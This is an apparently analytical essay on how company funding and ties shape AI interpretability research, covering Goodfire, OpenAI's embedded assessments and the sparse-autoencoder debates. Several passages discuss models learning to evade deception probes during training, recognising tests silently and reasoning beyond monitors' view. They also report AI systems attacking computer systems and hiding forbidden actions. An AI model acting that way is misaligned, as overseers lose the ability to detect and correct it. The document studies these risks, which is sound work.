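Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, had earlier co-founded the recruitment company RippleMatch, according to Work-Bench, a venture capital firm that backed both companies. His co-founder Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had led a research team at Google DeepMind. They started Goodfire in 2024 and have since announced two large rounds of investment:

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
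|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Not announced | Menlo Ventures |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital |

Torrence reported for Bloomberg, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, that the round took Goodfire's total funding to $209 million. About $59 million of that came from earlier investment, including a seed round.

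The law firm Pillsbury (2025), which advised on the deal, confirms that Anthropic took part in the Series A. Neither company announced how much Anthropic invested, but it was probably well below the round's $50 million total, since six other named investors took part. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. It is unclear whether Anthropic invested again in 2026. The press release in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) names five earlier investors who did. Anthropic is not among them, but the list ends with "and others".

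The total invested in Goodfire matters more than Anthropic's share of it. That total is about five times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its entire 2025 call for proposals. Another investor, Eric Schmidt, co-founded the philanthropy that runs an interpretability grant programme, so he now has a financial interest in the field his philanthropy supports.

A grant-maker like Open Philanthropy hopes for useful research, while Goodfire's venture capital investors need the company to become worth much more than its February 2026 valuation of $1.25 billion. If a buyer would pay ten times annual revenue, Goodfire would need $125 million a year in sales just to justify that valuation. Few organisations can spend that much on understanding AI models, and the most obvious are the frontier developers.

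### Where the researchers came from

At the time of the Series A, Goodfire described its team as coming from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nick Cammarata, for example, is a former OpenAI researcher. In its Series B announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company added universities to the list and said that its staff had left startups and nonprofits they had founded, or put academic careers on hold. Lee Sharkey, who led the *Open Problems* review, co-founded Apollo Research before joining Goodfire.

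Goodfire drew people from both frontier developers and independent groups. Neither announcement gives numbers, so it is impossible to say which lost more people. The field is small enough for a few moves to matter. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time. If so, a company that hired 15 of them would employ more than a tenth of the field.

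Whether these moves made the field more reliant on industry depends on where each person would otherwise have worked. McGrath, a senior researcher, left a frontier developer, while Sharkey, also senior, left an independent group for a company that has Anthropic as a shareholder. But independent groups have few permanent jobs, and some of the people who joined Goodfire might otherwise have joined Anthropic.

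The moves don't seem to have ended the research these people were doing. Sharkey's group at Apollo had been working on ways to split a model's weights, rather than its activity, into understandable parts. Ho's essay describes a later version of this method as one of Goodfire's research directions. This work is basic research with no obvious customer. But Goodfire's fellowship let trainees spend their three months on a product, which suggests a shift toward commercial work.

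### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire's first main product was Ember, a platform that lets customers directly inspect and change the features inside a model. By February 2026 Goodfire was describing a broader "model design environment", which customers use together with Goodfire's researchers. It has tools for examining a model and its training data, changing the model's behaviour and monitoring it in use.

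Ho explains the need for such tools with an example from OpenAI. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that something felt "off", but they had no way to diagnose the problem. Ho argues that with good interpretability tools, the company could have traced the odd behaviour to a specific change inside the model, and then to the training data that caused it. This is a sensible account of what the tools should do, but nobody has shown that the tools available at the time would have caught the problem.

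Goodfire's other line of business is science. Some AI models learn from biological data instead of text, and may pick up patterns that no biologist has noticed. Goodfire examined one such model, built by the company Prima Mente to read chemical marks on DNA, and found what it calls a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire also works with the Arc Institute, whose model Evo 2 learned from the DNA of many species. Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's internal activity.

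This scientific work is evidence against a simple story of capture. Goodfire studied how a DNA model represents evolution because a research institute needed to know, not because frontier developers did. Customers outside the AI industry can lead the field to study questions that neither Anthropic nor a safety funder would have chosen. But they are still customers, and Goodfire says it is selective about its partners, which it chooses from teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems".

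The company also publishes research that is hard to sell. In June 2026 alone it released a study of why larger models learn more and a method for detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. It also released a tool that predicts what a model will learn from a dataset, which looks more like a product.

### Training a model with its own internals

Goodfire's most contentious research uses interpretability to train models instead of just examining them. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model gives. A computer can easily score arithmetic or code, but scoring a long factual answer means looking up each claim, which is slow and expensive.

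A model's internal activity offers a cheaper source of scores, an idea that Goodfire calls "features as rewards". In outline, such a method has three steps:

1. The model answers many questions, and people or search tools mark which of its statements are false.
2. Researchers train a probe to predict these marks from the model's activations.
3. The model answers new questions, the probe scores the answers, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour answers with fewer suspected falsehoods.

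Goodfire reports that training of this kind halved the rate at which one language model hallucinated, or presented false statements as fact. That is a large improvement if the model stayed equally informative, but a model can also make fewer false claims by making fewer claims overall. If a model goes from 200 claims in a test, 40 of them false, to 100 claims, 20 of them false, the number of false claims has halved but a fifth of its claims are still false. The commercial value also depends on how well ordinary training for accuracy would do at the same cost.

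Many safety researchers object to this whole approach because training rewards whatever lowers the probe's reading. The model can stop making false statements, but it can also change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects them.

This is hard to spot because a developer who looks only at the probe's flags can see the same drop whether the model makes far fewer false statements or has learned to evade the probe. Suppose a model makes 1,000 false statements and the probe flags 900 of them. After training, the probe flags only 300. If it still catches nine in ten, about 333 false statements remain. If the model has learned to evade the probe, which now catches only four in ten, 750 remain.

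This would be a nuisance for false statements about chemistry or football, but it could be dangerous for deception, because probes are among the few tools that might reveal that a model is hiding its intentions. A developer who trained against a deception probe could end up with a deceptive model and a probe that fails to detect the deception, and would have less protection than before.

Goodfire argues that using interpretability in training is better than the usual method, in which developers feed a model data and watch its overall scores, mostly without knowing why the scores change. It says this leads to surprises like the version of ChatGPT that flattered users. In its view, internal signals let a developer target the part of the model responsible for a behaviour, which should make control more precise and more robust. This is a good argument for wanting better feedback, but it does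 not fully answer the objection that control of this kind may not be robust.

A developer can reduce the risk by checking the finished model's statements against outside sources, or by keeping a second probe out of the training and using it only for testing. The developer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processes the new model's answers. Training doesn't change the copy, so the new model can't evade the probe just by rearranging its own internals. It could still learn to phrase falsehoods in ways the probe doesn't detect.

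These checks work better for hallucinations than for deception. Anyone can look up whether a chemist was born in Leeds, but no reference source shows whether a model is being deceptive. It is therefore fairly safe to try the method on false statements, but success there is weak evidence that it would be safe to use against deception.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this dispute because tools for building better models probably have a larger market than tools for inspecting finished ones. Ho also gives a safety reason for the research, saying it could produce reliable ways to turn computing power into better-aligned models. Researchers with no investors might well have tried the same thing, but they could drop it more easily if the objection turned out to be right.

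### OpenAI's offer

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its staff scrambled to understand why. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in this period, and that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

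The price is about four times Goodfire's valuation in February, and more than $33 million for each of the 150 full-time interpretability researchers in Ho's estimate. It suggests that at least one frontier developer thinks interpretability is worth far more than the savings on filters that companies have measured. But part of the price would have been for scarce staff, and the companies were exploring a deal, which is weaker evidence than signing one.

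Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI was thus considering paying billions for a company partly because of a researcher it used to employ.

Goodfire turned the offer down, reportedly because its leaders thought they could be more valuable otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) relays this report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and leaves readers to judge the company's motives. Goodfire may have given up a large payout to stay independent, or its owners may have expected a higher price later. Either way, the refusal kept a large group of interpretability researchers outside the frontier developers. A sale would have moved them all into one of those companies, and Anthropic, as a Goodfire shareholder, would have profited from its rival's purchase.

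### The embedded assessment

The talks had covered a possible partnership as well as a purchase, and a partnership followed. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that would send staff to work inside the company as "embedded assessors".

| Assessor | What it will examine | Who gets the results |
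|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | The public, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
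| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor, debug and align training runs | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three, which mainly check OpenAI's safety work and report on it. Goodfire will use its own platform to find problems that OpenAI's researchers can fix, and OpenAI calls those researchers the primary audience.

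OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and publication, including a period of "responsible disclosure". OpenAI presents them as general protocols for embedded assessments, so they presumably apply to Goodfire. A cool-off period normally stops people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses. A disclosure period gives the company time to act before findings become public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that this is also one of the seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September.

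Goodfire has more conflicts to disclose than most assessors would. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns shares in it, one of its prominent employees used to work at OpenAI, and OpenAI has just tried to buy it. These conflicts could bias Goodfire for or against OpenAI. If Goodfire hopes for more business or a better offer from OpenAI, it has a reason to be lenient, while Anthropic might gain if Goodfire published something embarrassing about OpenAI. Disclosure lets readers take these interests into account but doesn't remove them.

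Agreements described by other assessors show more clearly how restrictive the terms can be. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that it accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves which staff Transluce sends and can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the board committee will get its full, unredacted findings.

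Apollo Research agreed that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said by early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

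These terms apply to Apollo and Transluce, and Goodfire may have negotiated different ones. The rule about internal models would affect Goodfire most, because Goodfire is supposed to monitor training runs, and a model in training is unreleased. Under Transluce's rule, Goodfire could publish almost nothing about a run until OpenAI released the resulting model, and nothing at all if OpenAI never released it.

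### Contractor or independent supplier

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. The description fits, since Goodfire worked on OpenAI's problem with its own tools and reported to OpenAI's staff, as a contractor would.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired that autumn, made a related complaint about the whole programme. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as an employee, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but of the four assignments,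 Goodfire's is the closest to a specific job.

Contract work of this kind can still make models safer. An engineer who finds a fault during training may prevent more harm than an auditor who reports it a year later. This becomes a problem if OpenAI also cites the arrangement as independent assurance, as Pymetrics did with an audit it had paid for. Goodfire's work on training makes the problem worse, because if OpenAI's researchers used Goodfire's probes to correct a model, those probes could no longer serve as an independent check on whether the correction worked.

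The more favourable reading is that Goodfire supplies several developers and so doesn't depend on any one of them. Goodfire has Anthropic as an investor, OpenAI as a partner, and Microsoft, Rakuten, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute among its other partners and customers. It could lose any one of them and carry on. A university group that needs a company's permission to study its model is in a much weaker position, as is an interpretability team that works for a single developer.

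This argument works only if no customer dominates. A company that gets 60% of its revenue from one of its ten customers depends on that customer. Even if its revenue is evenly spread, a supplier can become dependent on an industry as a whole. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had many clients, and no single one could ruin them, but the banks that issued securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. If every frontier developer prefers a supplier that keeps bad news private, selling to several of them doesn't make the supplier more independent.

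On the available evidence, Mowshowitz's description of this assessment is more convincing, because it follows from OpenAI's own account of whom the work is for. The refusal to sell counts in Goodfire's favour on the separate question of whether the company as a whole depends on frontier developers.

Goodfire's accounts would answer much of the question. The most useful details would be the share of revenue from frontier developers, any fee OpenAI pays for the assessment, and the size of Anthropic's stake, including any right to see information or influence decisions. A $1 million fee would matter little to a company that has raised $209 million, but a $50 million fee that OpenAI could choose whether to renew each year would give Goodfire a strong reason to keep OpenAI happy.

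Goodfire's contract with OpenAI would show who can block or delay publication, whether Goodfire may say that OpenAI has done so, and whether Goodfire can use what it learns to help other customers. It would also show who owns the probes Goodfire builds during the assessment. If OpenAI owns them, they add to its private tools, but if Goodfire can release them, other researchers benefit too.

The best evidence would be a list of everything Goodfire reports to OpenAI, compared with what it publishes. If Goodfire reported ten findings and published six, an outsider would need to know whether the other four contained trade secrets or just made OpenAI look bad. OpenAI is unlikely to publish such a list, but it already has a committee that will read Transluce's unredacted findings, and Goodfire could send its own unredacted findings to the same committee.

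## Whether company ties change what is studied, published and believed

Outsiders can compare the interpretability research that companies publish with research from elsewhere, although they cannot compare what Goodfire reports to OpenAI with what it publishes. If companies have captured the field, researchers outside them would likely keep working on company ideas after the evidence weighs against those ideas, and company teams would likely publish fewer unfavorable results than other researchers do.

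### The rush to sparse autoencoders

In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a tiny one-layer language model. Many others took up the method over the next year, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-up works as examples. Five came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and most of the rest came from nonprofits and independent researchers.

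University language researchers had been working on sparse codes since at least 2018, and a small group outside the companies, led by Hoagy Cunningham, published the same method for language models at about the same time as Anthropic. (Cunningham now works at Anthropic, and another member of the group, Lee Sharkey, at Goodfire.) So the field would probably have found sparse autoencoders without Anthropic, though perhaps with less excitement. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) then applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, which the outside researchers could not have done.

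Doubts soon followed. In July 2024, Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that running a model on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of its activity usually wastes more than 90%, or even 99%, of the computing power used to train the model.

Most papers made this hard to see by reporting the rise in prediction error on an ordinary scale, where going from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as going from 4.5 to 5.0. But the lower the error already is, the more computing power developers need to reduce it by the same amount. If error shrinks by 3.4% with every doubling of computing power, the rise from 4.5 to 5.0 wastes about seven-eighths of the computing power that went into the model, and the rise from 1.5 to 2.0 wastes more than 99%.

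Leo Gao of OpenAI publicly agreed with Bushnaq's main criticism and added that another common measure gave misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed, but noted that the conversion to computing power is difficult. He guessed that sparse autoencoders could still be useful. Both worked for companies that had invested in the method.

So far this looks like researchers following a promising result and then finding its faults, though following this particular group may have slowed the field. By 2019, university researchers who used probes had learned to compare them with simple baselines, because some probes appeared to extract more from random numbers than from a trained model. The newcomers mostly didn't know that literature, and nobody published a thorough comparison of sparse autoencoders with plain probes until 2025. If the older community had set the field's habits,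 someone might well have run one a year earlier. The delay seems to come from unfamiliarity with the earlier work rather than company ties, since researchers outside the companies were just as slow.

### The "mechanistic" label

Saphra and Wiegreffe wryly suggest that university researchers began to call their work "mechanistic" because students need advisers, funders need grant recipients, and student societies at elite universities discuss the subject over free pizza. They also quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who noticed that people about to start a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

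Researchers often applied the new name, "mechanistic interpretability", to much the same research as before. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, joked that the main difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be the authors' social network. In his popular guide to the field, Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. University researchers also kept some interests of their own, such as using linguistics and formal language theory to analyse models.

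This is good evidence that academics respond to money and students, but weak evidence of industry capture. The grants that Saphra and Wiegreffe mention came from charities, and adopting a new label doesn't in itself change what a group studies. The effect on students could be larger, because a student who arrives for the "mechanistic" work will probably choose from the problems that the mechanistic interpretability community cares about. Someone could measure this by comparing the topics of a university group's PhD theses before and after it adopted the label.

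### Negative results at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported their comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (SAEs are sparse autoencoders). They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even in prompts containing a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested their detectors on jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

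The team had good reason to expect sparse autoencoders to help, because a detector that uses only a few readable features should be less likely to rely on a coincidence, such as a phrase that appears in many of the harmful examples. But the detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which use all of the activity at one point in the model and were nearly perfect. The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

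Google published this disappointing result, so it does not hide all of them. But the result did Google little harm. It showed that probes, a simple tool that takes little compute, worked very well, and Google later put them into Gemini.

The team published its findings as an informal post because it didn't think they would make a good paper. Company researchers may find it easier to publish failures this way than PhD students do, because students need papers and reviewers are rarely enthusiastic about a method that didn't work.

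Researchers with university ties found much the same thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes built on sparse autoencoders under difficult conditions. The group included Max Tegmark of MIT, and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind. Sparse autoencoders at first looked useful for finding coincidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called their findings "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before.

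The criticism evidently did not harm the two lead researchers' careers. Subhash Kantamneni now works at Anthropic, and Josh Engels joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

Anthropic kept some work on sparse autoencoders going. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a new version from its fellowship and called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. This table sets their view beside the other main verdicts:

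| Source | Main affiliation | Verdict on sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Stanford | Much worse than prompting at steering |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | MIT and Google DeepMind | No consistent advantage over simple probes |
| Smith and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Worse than linear probes |
| *SAEs Are Good for Steering* | Universities | Much better at steering if researchers choose features well |
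| Goodfire's study for Rakuten | Goodfire | Better than plain probes on real messages |
| Der and colleagues | Anthropic's fellowship | Valuable, and worth improving |

The verdicts on the method do not divide neatly between companies and universities. Google DeepMind staff contributed to two of the three negative verdicts, and a university group produced one of the three favourable ones. The other two favourable verdicts came from Goodfire and Anthropic, the companies most committed to the method. A critic of industry influence would predict this, but the groups tested the method on different tasks, and a company may have committed to it because it worked on the company's own problems.

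### Second thoughts about the premise

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If so, examining neurons one at a time can't isolate the concepts, and researchers need a second network to separate them.

In November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by an Anthropic fellow and a co-author at the company, questioned this on Anthropic's own blog. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron helps the model write "John" in two unrelated settings, when the text is about the Gospel of John and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that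 cracks passwords. A description of what activates it doesn't mention John, so the neuron looks confusing until one checks its output.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* made fairly restrained claims about practical value. It reported that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although neurons steered models about as well as trained methods.

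In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that much of the field, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition, which came from an image model called InceptionV1. The researchers who first studied the model could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools, and reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of those neurons are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. This optimistic view also suits the business of Goodfire, which sells the ability to understand models.

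If Cammarata is right, Anthropic's influence helped lead many researchers on a detour. University researchers had been studying single neurons since 2017, and some of that work might have continued under other leadership. But Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's posts, which a company trying to protect its research programme would probably not have done. The detour looks like an honest mistake, made larger by the attention Anthropic attracts.

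### Two teams change direction

The disappointment with sparse autoencoders was part of a wider change at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called on researchers in industry and academia to join its team in turning towards practical problems. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic's researchers investigated whether Claude Sonnet could detect when it was being tested, simple steering worked better than complex methods.

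Here a company team openly tried to influence what academics study. One reader objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world. An academic field could lose something valuable by taking the company's advice, even if the advice was sincere. Over the next few years, researchers can see whether university papers move in the direction the company advised.

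Anthropic's update of 3 December 2026 further explains why its team changed course. For years, the team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

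One of the reasons is easy to check against a competitor's evidence. Developers can often catch a problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because two rivals have described a similar problem, it is less likely that Anthropic is using it as an excuse.

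AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team now also helps investigate such incidents and explain them to the public. This work is necessary, and the team knows the models best. But when a company investigates its own product, the public relies on it for both the evidence and the explanation. A full theory of neural networks would have carried less of this risk, because other researchers could have tested it on other models.

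### What companies hold back

Most of the evidence for tighter publication rules concerns research other than interpretability. Celia Ford's reporting on OpenAI and DeepMind describes restrictions on staff research in general. Sharkey and colleagues warn about selective publication in their review but give no example. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer blocking an interpretability paper.

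A blocked paper would be hard to discover. A company could also freely publish bad news about a method while suppressing bad news about a product. It is therefore more useful to look for interpretability findings that reflected badly on a model the company was selling.

Anthropic has published at least one finding that is awkward for the company. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool for describing activations in words to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, which makes Anthropic's safety tests less reliable. The finding did not stop the release, so publishing it cost Anthropic little revenue.

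OpenAI has also begun to publish bad news about its models. In September 2026, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track and disclose misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports covering the previous six months. The scheme is voluntary and not specific to interpretability, but it weakens the claim that developers publish only flattering findings. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they leave out.

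### Closed models

An outsider can't fully repeat a study of Claude's internals, because Anthropic sells access to Claude's answers but doesn't release the weights or let customers see the activations. For example, someone who doubts that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a "Texas" step to name the capital of the state containing Dallas can ask the model about Dallas, but can't suppress its Dallas features and observe the effect.

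Outsiders can try the same experiment on an open model. If the open model also uses a Texas step, the original finding becomes more believable. If it doesn't, the two models may work differently, and the claim about Haiku could still be true. Outsiders can therefore test whether a method works in general, but they can't confirm or refute a particular claim about a closed model.

Companies have made the general tests much easier:

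- Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, in 2024. Training these would be expensive for a university group. The Stanford researchers behind AxBench used them to show how poorly the method steered models.
- Anthropic's fellows released a tool for tracing the steps inside open models.
- Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read which concepts a model represents partway through its work. They released the code and an online demonstration on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

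Outsiders can use these tools to check most claims about methods and to run experiments that the companies neglected. For very large open models, the publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric supplies the hardware.

But free tools also draw outsiders towards the methods a company chose to support. Gemma Scope made sparse autoencoders easier to criticise, but it also kept more people working on them.

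Haley Moller argues in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* that unequal access makes interpretability "shallow for outsiders and deep for insiders". Moller cites a 2023 report on access for outside researchers, which found that people without access to a model's internals give up questions that need it. Dependence on the companies therefore changes what outsiders study, but this has become a smaller problem for general questions as open models have grown. Cammarata's essay, for instance, covers models with up to trillions of parameters.

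The problem remains for questions about a specific commercial model, such as why Claude attacked a computer system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods, but all the researchers worked for Anthropic. An outside team would need access to the same model and conversations to check the findings.

### Casper's ten predictions

Companies could also influence what people believe by presenting sound research too favourably. On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, then at MIT, made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. In the first, he gave a 99% chance that people would look at the inputs that activate a feature and judge whether they seemed to belong together. This is a weak test, because a feature can look meaningful without being useful for anything.

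In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper praised the "brilliant experiments" in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May, but said the paper had fallen short of his expectations. He was beginning to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach to interpretability better than practical safety work did.

A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, asked whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. According to the person who wrote the question, the first three of Casper's predictions had clearly come true and the other seven had not. The question resolved to "no".

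This doesn't settle whether Casper was right about Anthropic's motives. If Anthropic had skipped easy and useful tests because it only wanted publicity, outsiders had a year to run some of them on other strong models. Either the tests were hard, or few people wanted to run them. The market result also doesn't show whether there were three successes or seven.

One reader who replied to Casper thought it was reasonable for Anthropic to show first that the method worked on a large model, since independent researchers could run some of the other experiments but not that one. The reader also thought eye-catching results help build excitement about the field, but was prepared to side with Casper if Anthropic made no real progress on testing its methods within a year.

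In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers checked their explanations by changing the model's activity and reported how often the method failed. In another study that year, Anthropic's researchers found that a simple search of the training data by meaning competed well with sparse autoencoders for finding a model's hidden goal. The 2024 paper had warned readers not to make too much of features related to lying or power-seeking, because a model can represent lying without telling lies. Casper's worry about safety washing was reasonable when he wrote about it, but the later record fits it less well.

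### Hendrycks and Hiscott against the field

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against the whole programme of mechanistic interpretability. They compare a large AI model to the weather, a complex system that nobody forecasts by following every molecule. Because a modern model's weights fill terabytes, they argue, an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases in which an AI system is most likely to do something dangerous.

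Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record. Saliency maps, for example, barely changed when researchers randomized layers of an image model. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to other kinds on a different dataset. DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to receive fewer resources.

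In an essay he co-wrote, Hendrycks blames the field's popularity on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. But much of the essay's evidence came from companies, including DeepMind, which published both the study of its 70-billion-parameter model and the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The field's record is also slightly odd to hold against Anthropic, since Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from saliency maps.

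The essay recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual parts. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a professional interest in the comparison, though no obvious commercial one. Probes and simple steering have since succeeded, which supports part of his case because neither requires a detailed account of how a model works.

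### Potts's answer to the sceptics

Christopher Potts wrote his reply to sceptics for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. He rejects the argument that neural networks are too complex to understand. He says they should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and can observe everything that happens inside them. Biologists haven't given up, and Potts thinks AI researchers should be just as ambitious.

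Potts found it much harder to answer the charge that interpretability wasn't making AI safer. People noticed the problem with the flattering version of ChatGPT from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, neither step had used the model's internals. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for the long term.

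This was surprisingly candid for a meeting organised by two companies that promote interpretability as a route to safety. It suggests that people could accept the companies' invitation without adopting their message. But the organisers chose whom to invite, and Potts calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas. They might not have invited someone who thought the field was worthless.

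Anthropic could now offer its audit of Opus 4.6 as the kind of success Potts was looking for, but outsiders would have to rely on the company's account of how much the tools contributed.

Moller argues more broadly that a company's paper usually makes the case both that researchers have found something inside a model and that the company understands its models well enough to deserve trust. The first can be true without the second. Moller notes that Anthropic's web page about "emotion concepts" in Claude had a button inviting readers to try Claude. But Moller doesn't measure whether readers come away with too much confidence, and some of Anthropic's publicity is frank. For example, Anthropic said in its plain-language account of the Haiku study that a short prompt takes hours to analyse.

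### What a fair comparison would need

Comparisons of company and outside teams so far have two main weaknesses. The teams usually study different questions, and it is often hard to say who counts as an outsider. The *Open Problems* review had both company and outside authors, and some have since changed employers. Bilal Chughtai, for example, moved from Apollo Research to Google DeepMind.

A better study would give both kinds of team the same open models, the same amount of computing power and the same questions, such as whether a sparse autoencoder detects new jailbreaks better than a linear probe. Before starting, each team would register its measure of success and the simpler methods it would compare against, since researchers can make almost any tool look good by comparing it with a weak method. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger says researchers who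 work on steering are often not eager to compare it with fine-tuning, a strong alternative.

The teams would then have to publish every result, including the failures. Readers who weren't told who wrote each paper could judge whether its summary matched its findings. This would test for the bias that reviewers have found in company-sponsored drug trials.

Each researcher would also disclose grants, shares, free computing power, special access to models and recent or pending job offers. If researchers disclosed only their current affiliation, a PhD student who starts at Anthropic next month would count as independent.

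The study would have to be large. If company teams reported a favourable result 70% of the time and outside teams 50%, researchers would need about 90 studies from each side, or 180 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The five big AI conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban examined accepted only 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025. If the rates were 90% and 50%, about 17 studies from each side would be enough. A study of realistic size could find a very large bias but would probably miss a moderate one.

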